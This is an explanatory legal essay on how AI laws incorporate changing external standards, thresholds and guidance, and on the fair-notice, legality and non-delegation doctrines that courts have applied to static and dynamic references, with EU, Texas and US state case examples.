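# Fair notice limits on AI rules defined by changing external technical documents

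## How AI rules take their content from documents that change

Many laws on artificial intelligence (AI) define part of a duty by referring to a technical standard, a numerical threshold or an agency's guidance. A company has to consult that other text to learn what it must do. Somebody outside the legislature can usually revise the text later, which changes the duty without changing the statute.

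Three legal doctrines limit this practice. Fair notice requires that people be able to learn what the law forbids before the state punishes them for doing it. The legality principle, a European rule, requires offences and penalties to have an accessible and foreseeable legal basis at the time of the act. The non-delegation doctrine limits a legislature's power to hand lawmaking to another body. Courts developed all three long before AI, in disputes about other subjects, so applying them to AI rules largely means arguing from those cases.

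### Incorporation by reference

Incorporation by reference is a drafting technique that gives a document legal force by naming it in a law instead of reprinting its text. In *Incorporation by Reference in an Open-Government Age*, the American administrative lawyer Emily Bremer explains that US federal law treats the named document as if the regulation had set it out in full. Someone who looks up the federal workplace rule on overhead cranes, for example, finds a reference to an engineering standard and has to get the standard elsewhere.

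The most disputed of these references are to technical standards, which specify things like a product's size, strength or performance, or how to test it. In the United States, private organisations write these standards and companies follow them by choice. Coglianese, in *Introduction to Voluntary Codes and Standards*, stresses that a standard is not binding law until a lawmaking body incorporates it. Even before then, it can help establish in court how much care a business owed to the people it harmed.

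US federal regulations routinely incorporate outside documents by reference. Bremer (2019), in *Technical Standards Meet Administrative Law*, cites a federal database that listed more than 23,000 references to private standards in those regulations. The Office of the Federal Register, which publishes the regulations, once informally estimated that printing all the incorporated material would make the federal code six or seven times as long. The original purpose was to save paper, and since the 1970s federal policy has also preferred that agencies use existing private standards where they can rather than write their own.

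### Static and dynamic references

Suppose a rule states that "a developer shall test its model under Standard X." A private standards body publishes the first edition of Standard X in 2025. That edition calls for one round of safety tests before release, which the developer may run itself. The 2027 edition requires the developer to have an outside laboratory run the tests and to repeat them after every major update. In 2028, a developer releases a model that it has tested once, in-house.

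A static reference names one fixed edition of a document, so later revisions do not change the law. If the rule contains a static reference, the developer has done everything the rule required. The 2027 edition may be sound engineering advice, but it has no legal force until the lawmaker amends the rule to name it.

A dynamic reference adopts a document as revised from time to time, so each revision changes the law. Under such a reference, the same developer has broken the law, because from 2027 the rule requires an outside laboratory and this developer did not use one. It will break the rule again if it ships a major update without a new round of tests. The legislature did not vote on either requirement.

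The phrase "under Standard X" names no edition, so its wording alone does not settle whether the reference is dynamic. Careful drafters add "2025 edition" or "as revised from time to time". For US federal agencies, a general regulation limits an incorporation to the edition that the Office of the Federal Register has approved and excludes future amendments. A federal rule with the example's wording would therefore still require the 2025 tests in 2028. The regulation does not stop state legislatures from choosing a dynamic reference.

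Bremer defends the federal restriction because a fixed edition gives clear notice, letting both the agency and the regulated company know what the law required on a given day. Bremer also argues that the restriction keeps the decision with the agency, since a new edition may not serve the public even if the first one did. The drawback is that regulations become outdated. To adopt a new edition, an agency must normally publish a proposal and take public comments, which requires staff time it may not have. When Bremer wrote, the workplace safety agency OSHA still referred to crane standards from the 1960s.

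An outdated reference can even penalise careful developers. Suppose the 2027 edition of Standard X replaced one of the 2025 tests with a better one. A developer that ran only the better test would breach a static rule that refers to the 2025 edition. Agencies often respond by declining to enforce the old edition or by declaring the new one equivalent. Both are sensible, but when non-enforcement is informal, anyone who reads only the written law will be misled about how it is applied in practice.

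### The three doctrines

Fair notice depends on whether a person could know what the law required. In the United States it rests on the constitutional guarantee of due process, and its best-known branch is the vagueness doctrine, which voids laws too unclear to guide conduct or to restrain those who enforce them. For Standard X, the question is whether a developer could find the edition in force, read it and understand what to do. Federal regulations are also subject to a safeguard set by Congress. As Bremer explains in the 2019 guide, an agency that fails to publish a rule may not enforce it against anyone who lacked actual notice of it. A document incorporated by reference counts as published only if it is reasonably available to the people it affects and the Director of the Federal Register has approved the reference. Congress created the official publication system in 1935 in response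 to *Panama Refining Co. v. Ryan*, in which the government had tried to enforce a regulation that did not exist.

The legality principle, found in Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights and in many national constitutions, requires that a law existed at the time of the act and that the person could foresee how it would apply. It plainly protects a developer that released a model in 2026 after testing it under the 2025 edition, because the 2027 edition cannot make that release an offence retroactively. The 2028 release is a harder case. The 2027 edition had been published by then, but the only enacted law was a sentence that named Standard X, and a court has to decide whether that sentence was a sufficient basis for a penalty. The same problem arises in Europe with blanket offences, where one provision sets the penalty and another text describes the forbidden conduct.

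Non-delegation concerns whether the right body made the decision. US federal law is lenient here. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court kept its long-standing test, under which Congress may leave discretion to an agency if it supplies an "intelligible principle" that makes clear the general policy and the boundaries of the agency's power. The *Harvard Law Review*'s comment on the decision, also titled *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, notes that the Court has struck down statutes on this ground only twice, both times in 1935. One of those cases was *Panama Refining*, which also exposed the missing regulation. A stricter limit, private non-delegation, applies when the other body is not part of the government. The 2025 case also raised that issue, because the Federal Communications Commission relied on a private company to help run its telephone subsidy fund. According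 to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rejects Nondelegation Challenge To The FCC's Universal Service Fund* (2025), the Court found, six to three, that no impermissible transfer of power had taken place.

Because the doctrines protect different things, a reference can satisfy one and violate another. If the rule adopts Standard X as revised, and the standards body posts every edition online, free and in plain language, a year before it applies, developers have ample notice. But a private body still made the decision to require outside laboratories, and a court that takes non-delegation seriously may object to that however well the body publicised it.

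Static references can have the reverse problem. A legislature that read the 2025 edition and chose it has made the decision itself, and the legal scholar Jonathan Siegel, whom Bremer quotes, concludes that a static incorporation is no delegation at all. But publishers stop selling old editions, so a static reference can stop giving useful notice as it ages. OSHA complained in 2009 that the standards in its rules quickly went out of date and then became difficult to obtain, which made it hard for employers to comply.

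Fair notice and legality overlap more, but a penalty can satisfy one without the other. A developer that receives a letter from a regulator insisting on the 2027 tests knows exactly what the regulator wants. If no law gives the letter force, however, a penalty would still lack the legal basis that the legality principle requires. The US publication statute, by contrast, makes an exception for people with actual and timely notice of an unpublished rule, so the outcome can depend on what a particular company knew.

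### What the document does in law

The stakes depend on how the law uses the document. A legislature could make it a crime to release a model without the tests in Standard X. The document then defines an offence, and under a dynamic reference the developer of 2028 faces prosecution. If the legislature attaches only a civil penalty, the document defines a civil duty, and the developer may have to pay or obey a court order but will not be convicted.

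Other wordings keep the duty in the statute and give the document a supporting role. The statute might require a developer to test its model adequately and create a presumption of compliance for testing under Standard X. When the 2027 edition replaces the earlier one, a developer with the old tests loses the presumption, but it may still persuade the regulator by other evidence that its tests were adequate. A safe harbour protects a party from liability if it follows a named standard or framework, and it can do so even when the party has broken the underlying duty. If a company never followed the document, the state still has to prove a violation, just as it would without the safe harbour.

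The stakes fall from offence to civil duty to presumption to safe harbour, first because the penalty shrinks and then because the company is freer to ignore the document. A criminal conviction can take away a person's liberty and damage their reputation, which is also why US courts tolerate more vagueness in civil laws than in criminal ones. A civil duty also requires the company to follow the document, but the penalty for a breach is lighter. Under a presumption, the company can comply in some other way if it provides extra proof. A company that doesn't follow a safe harbour document gives up the benefit of the safe harbour.

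This order is approximate, because a civil penalty can be heavier than a small criminal fine. The European Court of Human Rights considers a penalty's nature and severity, as well as its label, when deciding whether it is criminal. A document that creates only a presumption of compliance can also become nearly compulsory in practice if companies have no other affordable way to prove that they comply. That pressure may matter more than the document's formal effect when a company decides how to test a model.

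### Four designs in AI law

Current AI laws take their content from changing texts in at least four ways. None of the four examples in the table leaves the definition of a crime to an outside document. Two of the examples come from the European Union's AI Act. Under *Article 40*, a product that meets a harmonised standard is presumed to conform to the requirements that standard covers. A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the European Commission's request to support an EU law. *Article 51* contains a compute threshold, based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The law presumes that a model above the threshold has high-impact capabilities and places extra duties on its developer.

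The European Commission has used guidance to fill a gap in the same Act. Guidance is an agency's published statement of how it reads or will enforce the law, issued without the procedure for binding rules. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) reports that critics found the Act's definition of general-purpose AI models vague, and that the Commission responded with guidelines whose criteria include the use of at least 10²³ operations in training. In the United States, the Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, ties a safe harbour to the "most recent version" of a risk-management profile from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency.

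| Design | Example | Legal effect | What changes the content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standard | EU AI Act, Article 40 | Presumption of conformity | A new edition, once the Commission publishes its reference |
| Compute threshold | EU AI Act, Article 51: 10²⁵ operations | Presumption that triggers extra duties | An amending act of the Commission |
| Agency guidance | Commission guidelines: 10²³ operations | Non-binding reading of who owes the duties | New guidelines |
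| Safe harbour tied to the latest version | Texas: NIST profile | Protection for a company that finds its own violation through internal review | A new version from NIST |

Only the Texas provision is a fully dynamic reference, since a new NIST profile counts without any action by the state. European standards come closer to the static model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes a review of each standard's substance before the Commission submits it for reference in the EU's Official Journal. The first standard to pass this review, EN 18286:2026, covers quality management and includes its year in its name. It became applicable on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

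Dependence on outside documents can delay the law itself. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists the missing standards among the reasons EU lawmakers postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The statutes that refer to these documents can also change. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) recounts that Colorado's AI Act of 2024 let companies show reasonable care through a risk programme consistent with another NIST framework. The governor signed the act's repeal on 14 May 2026, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) gives 1 January 2027 as the replacement's planned start date.

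Courts and scholars hold three views on when a law may incorporate a document that changes. The strictest is that only a fixed text can bind, because the lawmaker must have chosen the words people have to obey. The second is that a legislature may adopt a document as it changes, because it made that choice openly and can withdraw it at any time. The third, between these two, is that changing references are lawful only under conditions concerning who revises the document, how people learn of the revision, and what happens to those who relied on the old edition.

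## The view that only a fixed text can bind

The strictest of the three views is that only a fixed text can bind, because a legislature can't judge a text that doesn't yet exist when it votes, and people must be able to find a text to obey it. American state courts have reasoned this way since the nineteenth century, often in cases about drugs, where the lists and standards change frequently.

### Which edition a silent statute means

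The statute in *State v. Emery*, decided by the Ohio Supreme Court in 1896, referred to the United States Pharmacopoeia, a reference book that sets standards of strength and purity for drugs. The 1880 edition was in use when the legislature passed the statute. The book's revisers raised the standard for one drug in a later edition, and the accused sold some that fell short of the new standard. Nobody claimed that it fell short of the old one, so the sale was unlawful only under the later edition.

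In a one-paragraph opinion, the court chose the 1880 edition. It would not assume that the legislature had meant to include in the state's penal law a book that did not yet exist and whose contents legislators could not know. It added that if the later edition could make this sale a crime, the book's revisers would be creating and defining the offence, a power that belongs to the legislature and that the legislature cannot give away.

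The Ohio statute survived because the court read its reference as static. The court did not hold a dynamic reference unconstitutional, although its second reason suggests it would have done so if the statute had allowed no other reading. A Pennsylvania court also read a statute's reference as static in *Commonwealth v. Sweeney* (1915). It rejected the argument that compilers of drug books could create new offences by issuing new editions, because "the plainest principles of construction" confined the statute to editions that existed when it passed.

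In the mildest form of the fixed-text view, when a criminal statute names no edition, like the rule about "Standard X", a court reads it as adopting the edition that existed when the statute was enacted. The law stays in force, and a seller who meets that edition is safe. This approach works only because the legislature did not specify an edition, so it cannot help when a statute expressly adopts later ones.

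### Valium and aspirin

Washington State had such a statute. Once the federal government listed a drug as a controlled substance and notified the state board of pharmacy, the drug became controlled under state law thirty days after the federal order was published, unless the board objected within that time. If the board objected, it had to go through its own rule-making procedure.

Justice Stafford described what followed in *State v. Dougall* (1977). On 4 June 1975 the Federal Register, the US government's daily journal of rules and notices, published an order making diazepam (Valium) a controlled substance. The board did not object, hold a hearing or issue a rule, and the legislature did not amend the statute. Valium still became a controlled drug in Washington, on 2 July 1975 by the board's reckoning (thirty days from 4 June would be 4 July). The board told the state's prosecutors about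 the change on 26 April 1976. Less than two months later, the state charged Mike Dougall with possessing Valium.

All nine justices agreed that the charge could not stand, on two constitutional grounds. On due process, they asked whether a person of common intelligence could determine with reasonable certainty which drugs the state controlled. The only place to look was the Federal Register, which in their view even many lawyers could not readily get. If the board had to inform the prosecutors, an average citizen could hardly be presumed to know which drugs were controlled. The prosecuting attorney conceded at oral argument that he could not assure the court whether aspirin was a controlled substance without an up-to-date search of the Register.

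Stafford limited this first ground in a footnote, which set aside drugs that the board itself lists after a hearing and publishes in the Washington Administrative Code. Such a list can change as often as the federal one. Valium was different because the new crime appeared in neither the state's statutes nor its regulations. For purposes of notice, then, a text may change if people have a realistic way to follow the changes. Anyone can now search the Federal Register free online, so a court would find this part of the decision harder to justify today.

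The second ground was delegation. The court held that the legislature may adopt existing federal rules, but that any attempt to adopt future ones is void. The board's chance to object did not save the statute, because the change took effect through the board's inaction. A letter to every household in Washington on 5 June 1975 would have cured the lack of notice but not the delegation. The court relied on *Emery*, which it described as ruling that the Ohio legislature could not constitutionally adopt standards that did not yet exist. In fact, the Ohio court had only interpreted a statute.

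Notice can fail even when a state makes its own rule openly, as it did in Washington's next case, *State v. Jordan*. Stafford (1979) recounted that the pharmacy board held a hearing in May 1976 on whether to make ephedrine a "legend drug", which people may have only on prescription. The board adopted the rule and filed it for publication in the state code, and it took effect on 18 June. Six days later, police arrested William Jordan at Seattle-Tacoma Airport, where he was shipping one box of ephedrine and receiving another. He told them what the box contained and let them search his home. At his trial for the offence, a felony, he testified that he had not known of the change.

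The statute defined legend drugs as those restricted to prescription by "any applicable federal or state law or regulation". The court found that this did not tell readers where to start looking. The act listed no drugs, even as examples, and named no agency with the power to classify them. The ephedrine rule did not mention the act. To stay within the law, a person would have had to check every relevant state and federal statute and regulation, and keep checking them. The court compared the act unfavourably with the controlled substances statute, which contained detailed schedules and criteria for adding substances to them.

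*Jordan* is therefore weak support for the view that only a fixed text can bind. The court objected to a reference with no boundaries, and a statute that pointed to one agency and one list might have given adequate notice even if the list changed. The court returned to the subject later in 1979, in *In re Powell*.

### The "most recent edition" in Pennsylvania

Dougall and Jordan both faced criminal charges. In Pennsylvania's best-known case, *Mary Ann Protz v. Workers' Compensation Appeal Board (Derry Area School District)* (2017), the state's supreme court applied the delegation objection to a noncriminal dispute about money. Justice Wecht wrote for the majority.

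The statute, passed in 1996, required a doctor to rate a worker's impairment after the worker had received total disability benefits for 104 weeks. The doctor had to use the "most recent edition" of the American Medical Association's *Guides to the Evaluation of Permanent Impairment*. If the rating was 50% or higher, the law presumed that the worker was totally disabled, and benefits continued. If it was lower, the worker was classed as partially disabled and could receive at most 500 more weeks of payments. The *Guides* were in their fourth edition in 1996. The association published a fifth in 2001 and a sixth in 2008.

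Mary Ann Protz hurt her knee in 2007 while working for a Pennsylvania school district. In 2011 a doctor using the sixth edition of the American Medical Association's impairment guides rated her 10% impaired, and the district applied to move her to partial disability. She argued that the state legislature had unlawfully let the association set the criteria. An intermediate court agreed, but sent her case back for a new rating under the fourth edition, which had existed when the legislature voted. Both sides appealed.

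Pennsylvania's constitution gives the legislative power to the General Assembly. Under the court's precedents, the legislature must therefore make the basic policy choices itself and supply adequate standards to guide whoever fills in the rest. Wecht found that it had done neither, because it had expressed no preference about how to grade impairments and had put no limits on the association's discretion. The association could have written a formula that put virtually every claimant above 50%, or almost none. It could revise the book every ten years or every ten weeks, and each revision would become Pennsylvania law on publication.

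The statute also had no procedure to protect against arbitrary decisions. The association did not have to hold hearings, take public comments or explain its method in a form that a court could review. The doctors who write the *Guides* are not public employees whom the state can discipline or remove. The majority had no reason to suspect that the association had abused its position, but considered its good behaviour irrelevant because the constitution limits what power the legislature may hand over.

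The school district mainly argued that the legislature had made a policy choice to use the most up-to-date medical knowledge. Justice Baer (2017), dissenting in *Protz*, accepted this argument. The majority thought it circular, because a legislature could then escape the ban on delegation by deciding to delegate. The majority also doubted that the *Guides* contained only medical knowledge, and quoted a critic who wrote that they rest largely on "important and difficult normative judgments". That doubt also applies to some engineering standards, because a committee that sets an acceptable failure rate is deciding how much risk other people should bear.

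Under the majority's rule, a legislature may adopt existing standards, but it may not adopt later changes "sight unseen" unless it also gives criteria that guide and restrain the reviser. This exception permits some dynamic references, but a footnote suggests that it permits few when the reviser is a private publisher. The First Amendment may prevent a state from telling a private association what to publish, and the association was unlikely to follow one state's instructions when 44 states used or recommended its book. For a private document in national use, the rule therefore comes close to requiring a fixed edition.

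Unlike the Ohio court in 1896, the Pennsylvania court found no way to save the statute. It considered reading "most recent edition" to mean the most recent edition in 1996, but concluded that this "beggars belief", particularly since the legislature had written "Fourth Edition" elsewhere in the same act. It also considered deleting the offending words, but without the *Guides*, a phrase such as "fifty per centum impairment" had no meaning. The court therefore struck down the whole section, and Pennsylvania employers lost the rating procedure.

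Wecht, who wrote the *Protz* opinion, later described the doctrine as fairly modest. In *Nondelegation in Pennsylvania*, Wecht and McIntyre (2023) note that the state court struck down two delegations within about a year, while the U.S. Supreme Court has done so only twice in its history. They attribute the contrast to coincidence. Pennsylvania follows roughly the same "intelligible principle" test as the federal courts, they write, and the two statutes it rejected had no standards at all. They add that their court has never struck down a statute that contained such a principle but lacked procedural safeguards, and that good safeguards might even make up for a missing principle. On that reading, *Protz* allows some changing references, but a legislature must name the edition if it has given the reviser no guidance.

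### The repair and its present effects

Act 111, which the Pennsylvania legislature passed on 24 October 2018, requires doctors to use a specific edition, the "Sixth Edition, second printing", which WorkCompWriter's *PA Court Says "Protz-Fix" is Constitutionally OK* (2019) dates to April 2009. The act also lowered the threshold for total disability from 50% to 35%. In *PA AFL-CIO v. Com. of PA*, Judge Cohn Jubelirer (2019) rejected a challenge by a federation of labour unions, reasoning that the legislature had exercised its lawmaking power by adopting an existing set of standards as its own. The state supreme court affirmed in August 2020.

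The repair changes little in practice for a worker with Protz's rating, because 10% under the sixth edition is below the new 35% threshold as well as the old 50% one. The difference is political. Legislators have now voted for that edition, so injured workers who think it unfair know that legislators are responsible for it.

The repaired law still governs benefits. In *Sherri M. Connelly v. Keystone Home Health Service*, decided on 31 August 2026, Judge McCullough (2026) considered the case of a home health worker who injured her wrist in January 1994, before Pennsylvania had impairment ratings. A doctor examined Connelly in 2023 and found a whole-person impairment of 5%, and a judge moved her to partial disability. Her delegation argument was nearly the reverse of Protz's. She objected that the act ties ratings to one version of the *Guides*, which nobody updates and which may become obsolete.

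The court declined to reopen the question, as it had in dozens of unreported decisions since 2022. A legislature that chooses an ageing text has still made a choice, and legislators can decide later whether it remains sensible. The court also confirmed that the 2018 act applies to people injured before it passed. Workers have a right to benefits only until they become ineligible, and the act merely gave employers a way to show with medical evidence that a worker's status should change. A fixed edition therefore settles who wrote the rule, but does not guarantee that the rule in force on the day of an injury will govern the claim permanently.

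### Larkin's case against borrowed criminal law

The argument for fixed texts is most demanding in criminal law. Paul Larkin of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, makes it against an American conservation statute, the Lacey Act. Larkin explains in *The Dynamic Incorporation of Foreign Law* that the act makes it a federal offence to import, sell or buy fish, wildlife or plants that someone obtained "in violation of any foreign law". A person can go to prison for five years for doing so knowingly, or for one year for merely failing to take due care. Congress passed the act in 1900 to help American states enforce their game laws, extended it to foreign wildlife laws in the 1930s, and added foreign laws on timber and other plants in 2008.

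The reference has almost no limits. It covers the statutes, regulations and local ordinances of every country. A foreign rule can support a criminal conviction in the United States even if it carries only a civil penalty at home or the foreign country adopted it long after Congress voted. One federal appeals court accepted a Taiwanese board's "announcement" that was not technically a regulation. Another upheld a conviction after the foreign country's attorney general and one of its courts had concluded that the underlying rule was invalid. When the Justice Department investigated the Gibson Guitar Corporation over wood from Madagascar, it relied on at least one ministerial order that it had to translate into English.

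Larkin argues that a law imposing criminal liability must meet four conditions:

- The public must be able to get hold of it.
- It must be in English, the language in which Congress legislates.
- An average person must be able to understand it without a lawyer.
- It must be fixed and precise.

The first condition responds to the old presumption that everyone knows the criminal law. Larkin thinks that presumption was reasonable when the common law had nine felonies that all matched ordinary morality. It is already a fiction for the thousands of offences in modern American law, and absurd for foreign regulations that a government may not publish or keep up to date. Official interpretations cause the same difficulty, because an importer who finds the foreign statute may still not know how that country's ministry interprets it.

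Understanding a foreign law can also require knowledge of the legal system around it, such as which decrees count as law and which prevail in a conflict. In discussing fixity and precision, Larkin cites environmental provisions in foreign constitutions. By 2006, 63 constitutions guaranteed a right to a healthy environment, and some may bind private companies in ways the US Constitution does not. An importer would have to work out what each one prohibits.

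Larkin also makes the delegation argument and, like Siegel, sees no delegation when Congress adopts an existing text. But the Lacey Act gives foreign officials no principle to follow and no list of permitted subjects, and American voters cannot remove those officials.

Federal appeals courts have uniformly rejected this challenge, as Larkin acknowledges. They reason that Congress made the policy choice when it decided to keep illegally taken wildlife and plants out of American commerce, and that whether a particular shipment broke a foreign law is a question of fact, like others that a jury decides. Larkin replies that the foreign law is a rule of conduct, and that Congress has let foreign governments supply part of a criminal statute. The reply has some force, since an importer cannot know what conduct to avoid without reading the foreign rule, but accepting it would require the courts to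 change their position.

Most of Larkin's conditions concern access to a text more than its stability. If Congress had named one Madagascan order by its date, the reference would be static, but most American guitar makers still could not have read it. A technical standard written in plain English, free online, with every revision announced in advance, would meet the first three conditions even if it changed every year. The Lacey Act is a striking example because foreign law is hard to find and read, and it would be even if it never changed.

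### The federal one-edition rule

Part 51 of title 1 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2018) applies the fixed-text approach to US federal agencies by holding them to one approved edition of a publication: "Future amendments or revisions of the publication are not included."

Other provisions make the limit workable. According to the eCFR, the continuously updated online version of the code, an agency's rule must give the document's title, date, edition, author, publisher and identification number. The rule must also tell readers that the document is a requirement and where they can examine or obtain a copy. *How does an agency change or remove an approved incorporation?* (2022) requires an agency that later wants to use a changed version to publish notice of the change. As of June 2026, the eCFR showed no amendment to title 1 since December 2022.

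Bremer gives two reasons for the rule, clear notice and agency control, which match the two concerns the fixed-text view starts from. But they do not show that the Constitution requires a fixed edition. Part 51 is a regulation about how agencies may incorporate publications, and Congress can still refer to changing law in a statute, as it did in the Lacey Act.

### Crimes and civil duties

The arguments about notice belong mainly to criminal law. In both drug cases, the Washington court discussed fair notice of conduct that a *penal* statute forbids, and each of Larkin's four conditions concerns laws that impose criminal liability. Notice did not matter in *Protz*, because a worker with an injured knee does not plan her conduct around an impairment guide, and reading the sixth edition the day it came out would not have helped Protz. Civil duties raise a notice problem when they govern how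 a company must act, as a duty to test under Standard X would. But US courts tolerate more uncertainty in civil duties, and for federal agency rules much of the protection comes from the publication statute and part 51, which cover both civil and criminal rules.

The delegation objection also applies to laws that carry no punishment, because the constitutional clause in *Protz* vests all legislative power in the General Assembly and makes no exception for such laws. In a concurring opinion, Chief Justice Saylor (2017) suggested that the legislature may not incorporate future medical texts into a scheme that affects citizens' "substantial rights", at least without continuing legislative or administrative review. A civil penalty for failing to follow the latest edition of Standard X would very probably exceed that limit.

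It is less certain how this view applies to presumptions and safe harbours. After *Protz*, it is difficult to argue in Pennsylvania that a document imposes nothing, and so delegates nothing, because it only helps a party prove its case or only offers protection. The *Guides* in that case were used to decide whether a worker was presumed totally disabled, and the worker stood to lose a benefit. A company that loses a legal defence because a standards body has revised its document could make a similar complaint, though whether a court would treat that defence as a substantial right is an open question.

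Taken literally, the delegation argument would also rule out accepted ways of making criminal law. Congress may authorise an agency to write regulations whose violation is a federal crime, as Larkin notes, and agencies can amend those regulations. *Dougall* did not disturb the Washington board's power to list drugs through its own hearings. Even the courts most hostile to dynamic references therefore allow criminal law to change between votes of the legislature. They object when a change made elsewhere becomes a state's law before any official of that state has examined it.

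## The view that a legislature may adopt a document as it changes

On the second view, a law that follows a changing document is still the legislature's own. Legislators can't examine later editions in advance, but they choose the subject and the body whose changes they will accept, and they can repeal the reference if they dislike the results. Supporters add that following the changing document keeps the law in step with technical knowledge as any fixed edition would age. The leading American case concerns crimes on military bases.

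### State crimes on federal land

Congress makes the criminal law for federal enclaves, which are areas of federal land inside a state, such as army posts and air bases. It has defined serious crimes like murder and arson itself, and it leaves most minor ones to state law. Under the Assimilative Crimes Act, anyone who does something in an enclave that the surrounding state punishes, and that no federal statute punishes, commits a federal crime with the same penalty. The act refers to state laws "in force at the time of such act or omission", so the reference is dynamic.

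*United States v. Sharpnack* (Burton, 1958) tested this wording. The government charged Sharpnack with sex crimes involving two boys at Randolph Air Force Base in Texas in 1955. The charges relied on two articles that Texas had added to its penal code in 1950, two years after Congress passed the current version of the federal act. A federal trial court dismissed the case because it thought Congress had delegated its legislative power to the states, but the Supreme Court reversed the dismissal.

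Congress had already tried static references for more than a century. In 1832 the Supreme Court held that the first version of the act, passed in 1825, covered only state laws that existed that year, so New York's 1829 offence of third-degree burglary did not apply at West Point. Federal law in the enclaves fell behind as states amended their codes, and Congress re-enacted the statute seven times between 1866 and 1940 to catch up. The last three of those versions were dynamic only for repeals. An offence that a state repealed ceased to apply in the enclave at once, but a new state offence did not apply until Congress re-enacted the statute.

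Burton started from the undisputed point that Congress may write a criminal code for an enclave, and may do so by copying the state's. Congress need not study each state law, because its reason for copying them is that they already apply all around the base. If Congress can copy the code once, it can copy it again every year or even every day, and a statute that keeps the copy current has the same effect. Burton therefore called the act "a deliberate continuing adoption" of state law, not a delegation. He also relied on the facts that states pass these laws for their own government and that Congress can exclude any it dislikes.

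The comparison with daily copying is the weakest part of the argument. If Congress voted every day, a majority in either house could keep a Texas offence out of federal law by voting no. Under the automatic reference, the offence becomes federal law unless Congress passes a new statute to exclude it. Congress can still repeal the change, but those who object to it have to get that statute passed.

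Justice Douglas, joined by Justice Black, dissented. Douglas would have let Congress adopt a state's speeding laws as they change, because Congress would have settled the basic policy and left the details to the state. But Congress had never legislated on the sex crime in this case, and Douglas objected that federal law was growing "without Congress passing a bill". He warned that the next state law adopted this way might ban Sunday trading or require racial segregation on buses, and that such a law might never have won a majority in Congress.

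Under Douglas's distinction between policy and detail, a legislature has more freedom to adopt changing technical documents than changing penal codes. A statute that requires safety tests and leaves the testing method to Standard X looks much like the speeding example. A new edition that requires an outside laboratory to run the tests is harder to classify, because it also determines who may be trusted to run them.

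### Notice in *Sharpnack*

The Court in *Sharpnack* decided a dispute about delegation. It addressed access to the law in one sentence, where Justice Burton wrote that the borrowed law is "as definite and as ascertainable as are the state laws themselves." That is persuasive for an air base, because Texas publishes its penal code and enforces it outside the base, and the two articles had been in force for about five years at the time of the alleged crimes.

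A static reference would have given worse notice. After the 1832 ruling, a soldier at West Point who wanted to know the law had to find New York's criminal statutes as they stood in 1825, including any the state had since repealed. When people already live under the changing text, a dynamic reference spares them from learning two versions of it.

This reasoning depends on the source being public law that applies in a neighboring jurisdiction. A private technical standard may apply to nobody until a statute adopts it, and if the standard is hard to find, the duty is too. In *Dougall*, the Washington court objected that ordinary people couldn't follow the federal drug list. *Sharpnack* answers only the delegation objection, not this one, and only under the federal Constitution. State courts may read their own constitutions more strictly. Rossi's *Dynamic Incorporation of Federal Law* finds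 that many do, relying on non-delegation to bar state legislatures from adopting future federal law on subjects such as tax and health.

### The Pharmacopeia in federal law

Ten years after the Ohio court in *Emery* refused to apply a later edition of the United States Pharmacopoeia, Congress wrote the same book into federal law. Stark's *Is the Incorporation of the United States Pharmacopeia...* describes two ways in which the food and drug statutes of 1906 and 1938 use it. They define a "drug" to include any article listed in the book, so its publisher can extend the statute's reach and the Food and Drug Administration's jurisdiction by adding an entry. They also use the book's standards to define when a drug is adulterated or misbranded, and violations carry criminal penalties. The 1938 act covers the book's supplements as well, so a standard can change between editions.

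A federal court, unlike the one in *Emery*, would ask whether a drug met the standard in force when the seller sold it. The publisher's revisers therefore change what counts as a crime under federal law, which the Ohio court thought they could not do under state law.

Stark considers the arrangement unconstitutional because it gives power to a private trade organisation without an intelligible principle from Congress to guide it. Defenders rely on precedent and practical necessity, but neither persuades Stark. Still, the arrangement has lasted for more than a century, which is good evidence that drug makers and regulators can work with a changing criminal standard, but weaker evidence that the Constitution permits one.

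Wisconsin's supreme court approved a similar reference under state law in *State v. Wakeen* (1953). The state defined "drug" by naming the Pharmacopoeia and two other reference books, which experts revise from time to time. The court found no delegation, partly because the compilers were eminent and had not written the books in response to the statute. It also noted that Congress and many other states used the same books. This last reason is somewhat circular, since each legislature's practice helps to justify the others'.

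### Documents written for other purposes

New Mexico's supreme court relied on *Wakeen*, among other cases, when it considered the American Medical Association's impairment guides, the same book that later divided the Pennsylvania court in *Protz*. In *Madrid v. St. Joseph Hosp*, Chief Justice Baca (1996) wrote the opinion upholding the "most recent edition" wording. Virginia Madrid, a nurse, had hurt her back at work. Her doctor restricted her from heavy lifting but rated her impairment at zero. Because she had found a new job at the same pay or better, that rating decided her claim, and she received no permanent disability benefits.

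Baca found no delegation in the statute. It reasoned mainly that a private group doesn't make law when it writes a document for its own reasons, even if a legislature later uses the document. Baca took this principle from a Maine case about a rule that pharmacists have a degree from a school accredited by a national council. The council assessed schools for many purposes besides licensing pharmacists in Maine. Likewise, the medical association wrote its guides to make impairment ratings more objective wherever impairment is rated, including in Social Security cases.

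One practical reason for this conclusion was that New Mexico's legislature could not be expected to write its own medical standards or keep them current. The statute also left room for judgment, because doctors could use comparable publications from the association when the guides were inadequate. Judges adjusted the rating for age, education and remaining physical capacity when workers could not return to their old pay.

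The independence argument fits the impairment guides less well than it fits a school accreditation list. Baca's opinion lists sixteen states that used the guides or a similar method for workers' compensation, and by the time of *Protz* most states used or recommended the guides. Because so many states rely on them, the doctors who revise them know that their changes will raise or lower benefits, even if they try to think only about medicine.

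Madrid and another worker also argued that changing editions were unfair because two people hurt on the same day could be rated under different editions, and so receive different benefits, if one took longer to recover. The court replied that the two were not in similar situations, and that the one who recovered more slowly would gain from current medical knowledge. This reply depends on the new edition being more accurate, and is weaker if the revisers have simply made the ratings stricter.

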